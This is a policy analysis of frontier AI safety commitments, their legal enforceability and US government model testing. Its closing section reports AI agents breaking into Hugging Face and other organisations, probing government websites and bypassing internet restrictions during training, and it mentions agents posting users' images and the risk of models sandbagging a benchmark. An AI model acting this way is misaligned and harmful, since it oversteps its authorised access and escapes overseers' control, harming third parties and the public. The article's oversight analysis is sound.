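Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. It added that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The complaint is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline it had accepted.

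### Late and missing safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without publishing a safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google said in May that it would publish a detailed technical report when the final version became fully available, and a longer report appeared in late June.

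That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company replied that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. The public had learned little about the outside tests. Gemini 2.5's model card, the short report that accompanies a model, ran to 17 pages and spent half a page on external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

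Google's defense has some merit. The 2023 text called for a report on every significant public release but set no deadline, and Google's stated policy was to publish one detailed report for each family of models. But a report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and by June they had been using this one for three months. The study of the 2023 commitments had given Google 86% for public reporting only months earlier, so a good score was little assurance that a company would report promptly on its next model.

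In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether Google needed to test a model again after updating Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic asked whether Google had published any for the update, and reported the response in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had also carried out further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

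The first answer is hard to reconcile with a score that more than doubled, although solving abstract puzzles may have little to do with the dangers that Google's framework covers. If the second answer is accurate, Google did the testing its framework calls for, but outsiders had no results to confirm it.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in September over its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not published them. In February, the same watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the same California law, and the company rejected its reading of the framework. The September complaint may be harder to answer if the framework clearly promises those assessments, because it is easier to show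 that a document is missing than to establish what a clause means.

Companies sometimes do more than they promised. Two weeks after that complaint, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The 2023 commitments didn't require this. The decision is evidence that a company can act on its own test results even when that means holding back a model, though the public has only OpenAI's account of what the tests found.

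Legal duties don't guarantee that companies publish everything either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, reported 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models lacked one. That is a compliance rate of roughly two thirds, not much above the 60% of Seoul signatories with a safety framework, though the rates are only loosely comparable because one counts models and the other companies. But many more developers had published summaries by the time enforcement began, which suggests that the prospect of penalties had some effect. A regulator can also now pursue developers whose summaries are missing, whereas nobody can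 compel a Seoul signatory to write its framework.

### What makes a promise checkable

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, with a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. "Protect children" includes neither. A company could meet this standard by promising to publish the results of a model's chemical and biological weapons tests on the day it releases the model.

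Commitments should also fit the companies that make them, which Palantir's promise to guard frontier model weights did not. The Biden administration corrected this mismatch in 2024, when it obtained promises to combat sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

Finally, companies should publish evidence of what they have done. The researchers suggest a transparency report six months after a company makes its commitments. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its promises alongside the steps it has taken, but note that the page doesn't prove those steps are sufficient. Companies can also judge themselves too generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already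 public.

The table applies these tests to the main promises in the accord and the December agreement on deadlines.

| Promise | Precise enough for a yes-or-no answer? | Fits all six companies? | Public evidence promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026 | Yes, as to whether it exists | Yes | Yes, the roadmap itself |
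| Have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Yes, as to whether they exist | Yes | No |
| Have a board committee oversee the controls | Partly, since "independent" has no definition | Yes, though boards differ in independence | No |
| Monitor models with "robust" controls | No | Poorly for open-weight models | No |
| Ensure that models don't hack other systems | Partly | Poorly for open-weight models | No |

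A single break-in could show that a company had broken its promise about hacking, but a year without a reported break-in would be much weaker evidence that it had kept the promise, since it might have missed one or not disclosed it.

The wording on break-ins has also changed. The accord forbids models to access technical systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement quoted by CNA refers to "unexpected" ways. A developer whose agents have escaped several times may well expect another escape without intending it, and the newer wording, read literally, wouldn't cover that escape.

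The accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did. It applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted by The Western Journal, and only six have signed it. The main difficulty is open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia can monitor a model during training and test it thoroughly before publishing the weights. After that, it can't see what the model does on other people's computers, so it can't fully keep a promise to monitor the model throughout deployment.

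The accord does worst on public evidence. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Even without a new agreement, each signatory could give outsiders more to check by naming its auditor, publishing its minimum standards, and releasing a summary of the first audit with the sensitive details removed. The researchers recommend a report six months after the signing, which would be due on 29 March 2027.

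## Can a voluntary commitment be enforced in law?

A company does not break the law just by dropping a voluntary commitment. But someone may have a claim under existing law if the commitment misled customers or investors, became a term in a contract, or helped define what a careful developer does. As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have held a frontier developer to a safety promise on any of these grounds.

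| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (deception) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | The FTC | An order, with civil penalties if the company breaks it |
| State consumer law | Much the same, though private plaintiffs usually need a loss as well | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers | Orders, refunds, civil penalties even for a first breach |
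| Securities law | A misleading statement important to investors and, in most cases, intent or recklessness | The SEC and investors | Penalties, damages |
| Contract | A term covering the conduct, and a breach of it | The other party | Damages, an end to the contract |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused harm | The injured person or firm | Damages |

### The ban on deceptive practices

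Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Four days after the first companies made the 2023 commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could use this ban to enforce them.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarizes the test for deception that the FTC restated in July 2026. A company's statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the claim. But only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so a disappointed customer has to either persuade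 the agency to act or use another law.

The remedy for a first breach is usually mild. In October 2026 the FTC accused Greenway, a group of car dealers in Florida, of charging more than 92% of its customers an average of $3,354 above the advertised price. Greenway settled without paying a penalty, according to National Law Review's *Recent Developments Signal Shift In FTC Enforcement Strategy, Not Enforcement Priorities* (2026). It must stop the practice and send the FTC compliance reports, and each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's use of ordinary injunction suits to win refunds for consumers. The FTC can still obtain money if a company breaks a specific rule or another statute, and Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* mentions settlements with digital businesses of $100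 million or more.

Twitter broke a promise to its users, then broke the legal order that resulted. Its privacy policy promised measures to protect users' information from unauthorized access, but in 2009 hackers twice took administrative control of the service. Under a settlement that became final in 2011, Twitter paid nothing but was ordered to run a security program and have an outside assessor check it every two years for ten years. In 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking that order by using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security to target advertisements.

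### A signatory without an auditor

Suppose one of the accord's six signatories misses the 31 December 2026 deadline for hiring an external auditor.

The FTC would first have to show that the company had claimed it would have the controls. In the accord's key passage, the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls, which on its own is an opinion about good practice. But the document is titled "Joint Commitment", and near the end it says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Mark Zuckerberg read it the same way in a post quoted by The Western Journal, writing that the leaders of the major American labs "have committed to implementing" controls and audits. The FTC judges the overall impression a text gives, so the word "should" probably wouldn't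 protect the company.

The December deadline is harder to enforce against the company because the accord itself has no deadline. The date comes from a White House statement about what the companies had agreed. The FTC would want a statement from the company itself, such as a blog post or sales brochure that repeats the date. The company could also argue that an outside group that already tests its models is enough, since the accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator". That is a fair reading of the September text but not of the December statement, under which the companies were to hire an auditor.

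The FTC would then have to show that reasonable consumers were likely to be misled. The accord would help it do so, because its signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The timing of a company's disclosure matters more. A company that announces on 31 December that its auditor will start in March has misled few people. If it says nothing and lets customers assume that an auditor is at work, its silence becomes more misleading every month. A company that honestly intended in September to keep its promise wouldn't have a complete defense, because the FTC has long treated published promises about personal data as continuing claims about what a company does.

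Finally, the promise must be likely to affect customers' choices. The FTC generally presumes that an explicit claim is. A hospital or bank might refuse to buy an unaudited model, though a student using a chatbot to revise an essay may not care about auditors. The agency could also cite the Melbourne survey, in which most people said that such safeguards would make them trust AI more. The company would answer that millions of people used its models before it promised any audit. The FTC needs to show only a likely effect, so no customer would have to testify that they relied on the accord.

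The case would be weak on 1 January and much stronger by the summer, especially if the company had advertised itself as independently audited. Even then, the FTC might win only an order against further false claims, which the company could obey by withdrawing its promise. To make the company hire an auditor, the FTC would have to ask for outside assessments like those it imposed on Twitter. If the company then went a year without an auditor, and a court counted each day as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $19 million, or two weeks' revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year.

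### Whether the accord is too vague to enforce

Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, thinks the agency could enforce the accord. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the FTC could punish companies that break their public commitments.

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States disagrees in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee can require companies to accept security conditions on foreign investments, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The former official objects that no one can disprove statements worded with "believe" and "should", and that the signatories used "will" only when promising to hold regular meetings.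 Wheeler (2026) adds in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Chilson and Londono are right about the FTC's authority, because Section 5 applies to a promise whether or not the company had to make it. But much of the text is too vague to support a case, as the critics argue, because it lets the companies decide what words such as "robust" mean. The former official does, however, overlook the phrase "are committed to doing this". The promise to hire an auditor is one of the few parts of the arrangement precise enough to support a case, and it became so only when the December meeting set a date.

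### State consumer law

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) notes that these laws have long been understood to be valid alongside Section 5 unless they conflict with it so much that the two can't coexist. State laws are often stronger than the federal ban. California, for example, can seek up to $2,500 per violation without first obtaining an order, and a company with millions of customers in the state could face many violations.

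State officials are already using these laws against AI companies. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 14 October, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported the next day. That case concerns young people's safety and mental health, so it may never address the company's promises about catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois can also act more directly, because their frontier AI laws make a company's safety framework binding.

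Consumers can usually sue too, but most would struggle to show a loss. Someone who paid $20 a month for a chatbot that worked well would have to argue that it was worth less without an auditor.

### Investors and securities law

Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded. If one of them misled investors about its safety controls, the SEC could sue for fraud, as Arnold & Porter warned the accord's signatories. Investors could sue too, but they would have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the share price fell because the truth came out. The lack of an auditor might not affect the price, but a serious break-in by the company's AI agents might. Investors would then look for earlier assurances that the company had such agents under control.

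Phrases such as "we believe" only partly protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A company might therefore mislead investors if it calls outside audits "critical" but has no plan to arrange one.

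A company about to list its shares runs a greater risk. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration documents without proving intent. Listed companies have some statutory protection for predictions they make with suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Lawyers preparing an offering will therefore want to check every safety promise the company repeats in the registration documents.

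The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds for securities fraud in 2023, after Russian hackers had used the company's software to enter government networks. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, although SolarWinds had written the statement mainly for customers. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

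### Contracts with customers and the government

The accord itself is probably not a contract, because a contract normally requires an exchange and the government promised the companies nothing in return for their signatures. A customer can make the accord's controls contractual by adding them to a purchase agreement. If the developer in the example had promised a hospital that it would have an external auditor, the hospital could object on 1 January. It might be able to end the contract, but it could recover substantial damages only if the lack of an auditor had caused it a loss.

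Breaking a promise in a federal contract is legally much riskier. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the false claim can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. An AI company could face such a suit if it billed an agency while falsely certifying that an outside auditor had checked its controls.

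The falsehood must still matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if officials keep paying even though they know about the breach, that is strong evidence against a claim. An administration that tolerated missed deadlines could therefore weaken later suits over them.

### When a promise becomes evidence of reasonable care

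A victim suing for negligence over a break-in by an AI agent could use the accord as evidence of what careful developers do, even against a developer that never signed it. The six signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have robust controls. Crowell & Moring notes that far more companies deploy models than train them, so the accord could also be used against a business that only runs someone else's model.

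In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the best-known American case on industry practice, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios for that purpose at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices. Other companies' practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. A developer that never signed the accord could argue that it was an aspiration of six rivals in 2026, but that argument will be weaker if all six have working audits in 2028.

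Londono says audits could benefit careful developers by helping courts tell negligence from an accident. This is plausible if the auditor looked for the fault that caused the harm. A clean report would prove much less if the audit used only the company's own modest standards. Causation is similarly difficult for the victim, who must show that an auditor would probably have found the fault in time. An auditor hired on 31 December, for example, would have had little time to find it before a break-in on 2 January.

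Companies may also face legal trouble for keeping their promises. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared minimum standard for audits should be easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly, but the antitrust risk gives companies a reason to keep their common standards modest.

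### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord was signed, that it was investigating AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The investigation had begun in the summer, so it wasn't a response to the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) identifies the investigation's legal basis as the ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

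The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 15 October 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The News International reported that each demand is more than 50 pages long (*OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC wants records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to question senior executives under oath. Engadget expected the FTC to send demands to other AI companies. It is unclear how far the inquiry had progressed by early December.

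The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. Since the inquiry began before the accord, any broken promise it finds is more likely to come from a safety framework, a privacy policy or the 2023 commitments than from the accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers, reports that OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public hosting sites without the company's knowledge. If that is true, the FTC might have an easier case over the images than over the hacking of other companies, because it has brought many cases about personal data and the people affected were OpenAI's own customers.

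The FTC could also act without finding a broken promise. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency has used this power against companies that failed to secure personal data. It doesn't have to prove intent, so the power could cover accidental break-ins by a developer's agents. But the FTC would have to show injury to consumers, and a break-in at another AI company may not injure any.

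The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. He has also warned that companies may cite safety when lobbying for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. These views are compatible, since a person can favor strict enforcement of existing laws and distrust new ones. His position is more awkward because he helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord, while the FTC is investigating two of the companies that signed it.

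### What the FTC had retreated from

A year earlier, the FTC had seemed to be withdrawing from AI cases. Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of the FTC's past investigations and orders. cybertechmag's *America's AI watchdog is losing its bite* (2025) quotes Leah Frazier, who had worked at the agency for 17 years. She distinguished cases in which AI companies mislead consumers from a second group of cases with a different level of political support. As an example of misleading claims, she gave Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The FTC had accused the company in 2024 of exaggerating what the scanners could detect.

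In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed product reviews from very little information. The agency had charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive others, not with breaking a promise of its own. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, had dissented. In canceling the order, the agency gave up a broad theory of responsibility for misuse but kept the rule that companies must tell their own customers the truth.

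By July 2026 the FTC was reading the ban on deception broadly. In a proposed policy statement, it warns AI companies against distorting their models' answers to serve undisclosed aims. The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim for the truth because companies have marketed them as tools that produce the best output possible (Holland & Knight, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls this "a fairly aggressive theory". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, object that AI services' claims about accuracy and fairness can't be grounds for a deception case at all.

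If the FTC can treat general marketing about good answers as a promise, it can hardly say that the accord six company leaders signed at the White House is too vague to count as one. If Szóka and colleagues are right, much of the accord would be as hard to enforce as those marketing claims, although it is easier to prove that a company has no auditor than that an answer is inaccurate. No court has ruled on either argument, and most FTC cases settle before a ruling. A settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could still be important, because FTC orders commonly last 20 years and could require outside safety assessments.

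## What the government can check for itself

A company's promise to test its models is easier to trust if someone outside the company can repeat the tests. The federal government now has two ways to repeat them, and both depend on the developer's consent. CAISI, the testing office in the Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers. Trump's order of June 2026 added a classified test of hacking ability, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the pass mark. Both schemes focus on models nearly ready for release, but the best-documented break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened earlier, during the companies' own tests and training.

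### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when Biden was president and CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

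Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five as all the major American frontier labs. Meta and Nvidia were not among them, so two of the accord's six signatories had no announced testing agreement in May. Microsoft had one but later stayed out of the accord.

Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Access to these versions is the most valuable part of the arrangement. If a finished model refuses to discuss a nerve agent, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the information or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters because users find ways around safeguards, and anyone who steals the model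 weights can remove the safeguards.

CAISI looks mainly at cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It also uses its tests to track how American models compare with foreign ones.

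NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release. It describes the aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. A developer could therefore launch a model the day after receiving a worrying test result. The Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's models rested on other powers, not on the testing agreements.

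CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else make one. But CAISI could still publish which models it tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation was thorough.

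### A small office without a permanent head

Congress's explanatory statement for the 2026 budget gives CAISI "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

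The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. It is unclear what Congress has since approved.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
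|---|---|
| Congress's ceiling for 2026 | $10 million |
| Working budget in 2026, including the loan (IFP) | $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 (Gates and Szakal) | $28 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026 | $100 million |

IFP's minimal center would run basic tests on new American and foreign models. The $84 million version would do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, including regular monitoring of foreign AI and work with the intelligence agencies. IFP, which wants CAISI to grow, based these figures on interviews with people at testing organizations and on staffing at comparable bodies, so they are informed guesses.

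NIST's presentation gives no staff number. IFP assumes that a technical expert costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing time or contractors. This is a rough estimate of the size of office Congress is funding, since junior staff cost less and some experts may be on loan from elsewhere.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Comparing the two budgets directly, at about $80 million and $10 million, is more informative than adjusting for government spending, because both offices are trying to keep up with the same few models. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to testing as Britain does. That is a poor way to set a budget, because testing a model costs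 much the same whatever the size of the country.

Leadership turnover has been a problem as well as money. In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days. According to a Washington Post report recounted by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one, so the government will have trouble filling the post if it rules them out.

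After Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. No statute protects the center's independence, so its staff would have little recourse if appointees did soften its findings.

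### Why Trump ordered a second test

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), warns that AI models can find previously unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws and repair them, but they have to do so before attackers exploit them, and a hospital or a small bank usually repairs its systems more slowly than a criminal attacks them.

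IFP describes a government caught unprepared. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads at short notice. Weeks after Mythos came out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, still couldn't use it. CAISI's agreements evidently hadn't ensured that news of a dangerous capability, or access to the model, reached the agencies that needed it.

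In early May, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware. The order Trump was due to sign later that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives argued 90 days would slow product releases, and that some wanted no more than 14. Trump called off the signing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

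The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, which cuts the industry's maximum wait under the voluntary scheme by two-thirds. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found one other notable change, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

### How the June order's testing works

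Section 3 of order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the scheme with other agencies. It has five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
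3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses before others get it.

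The order's text places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. People often describe them instead as the period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so two days of access would also satisfy the order. A developer that never asks about a model stays outside the scheme.

If the test goes badly, the government may share its assessment with the developer, but the order provides for nothing further. The order also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not meet the threshold, and the government would have to rely on CAISI to notice the danger. Section 3 doesn't name CAISI, whose only link to the scheme is that the commerce secretary takes part through the director of NIST.

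According to the text published by the White House, nothing in Section 3 of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause only stops officials from using Section 3 as a basis for licensing. Another part of the order preserves any authority agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order.

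Lawyers expect that the scheme will not stay voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says it could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight" and advises developers to consider the 30 days when they plan releases. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. That overlooks the dozens of evaluations CAISI had already done, but the firm is right that a later government could make this kind of secret benchmark and review period compulsory.

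The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws, and it may want to study a flaw that the public would want repaired quickly. The article proposes that federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess models against the standard, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure premises and work for the defense agencies, though that work may make them reluctant to contradict those agencies.

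The article also recommends that NIST publish the qualifications for a trusted partner. Early access to the best hacking model available is valuable to a security firm or a bank. If nobody knows how officials and developers choose the partners, a company that is left out can't tell whether it didn't meet the qualifications or lacked connections.

### What agencies delivered in August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August, the White House said the framework was final but did not release it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also declined to tell reporters when companies would start using the framework or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The agencies apparently met the deadline, but the only public evidence is the White House's statement.

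In September the framework was still secret. CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose that a review had happened or publish its results. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House to release the framework.

Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them or train it to do badly on purpose. That reason is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Universities, for example, publish their exam rules and the names of their graduates, even though they keep the questions secret until the exam.

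OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the only model known to have gone through the process. Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted it for review and that the process had been "productive". It is unclear how long the government had the model, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. It is also unclear which other developers have submitted models. Because outsiders cannot tell a company that submitted a model from one that refused, companies have much less reputational reason to join a voluntary scheme.

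### The agent incidents of 2026

The framework became final only weeks after AI agents breached several companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The best-known case began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It made this public on a Tuesday, almost certainly 21 July, judging by Representative Jay Obernolte's remarks in FedScoop.

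Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentions a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed around 9 September.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to that month's report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also described a 20 September episode in which an agent contacted an outside service during training despite measures meant to prevent it. Press Trust of India covered this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

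| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the government was told | When the public was told, and by whom | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Unclear | 16 July, by Hugging Face; about 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 days to the first notice, about 10 to OpenAI's |
| Anthropic: three organizations breached | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
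| Anthropic: fourth case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 9 September, by Anthropic | Unknown |
| OpenAI: government websites probed | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September, by OpenAI | Probably three weeks or more |
| OpenAI: outside service contacted in training | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September, by OpenAI | 5 days at most |

The delays are measured from the start of each incident. Meta has also reported that a model reached beyond its test environment, but the dates are unclear. It is also unclear whether Google had a comparable case.

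The worst gap is in the fourth column. Federal law doesn't require a developer to tell the government about such an episode, so there is no register of the dates. The Super Intelligence Force's warning about "delayed notification" suggests that its leaders thought at least one company had been slow to report one.

### Would the government's tests have caught them?

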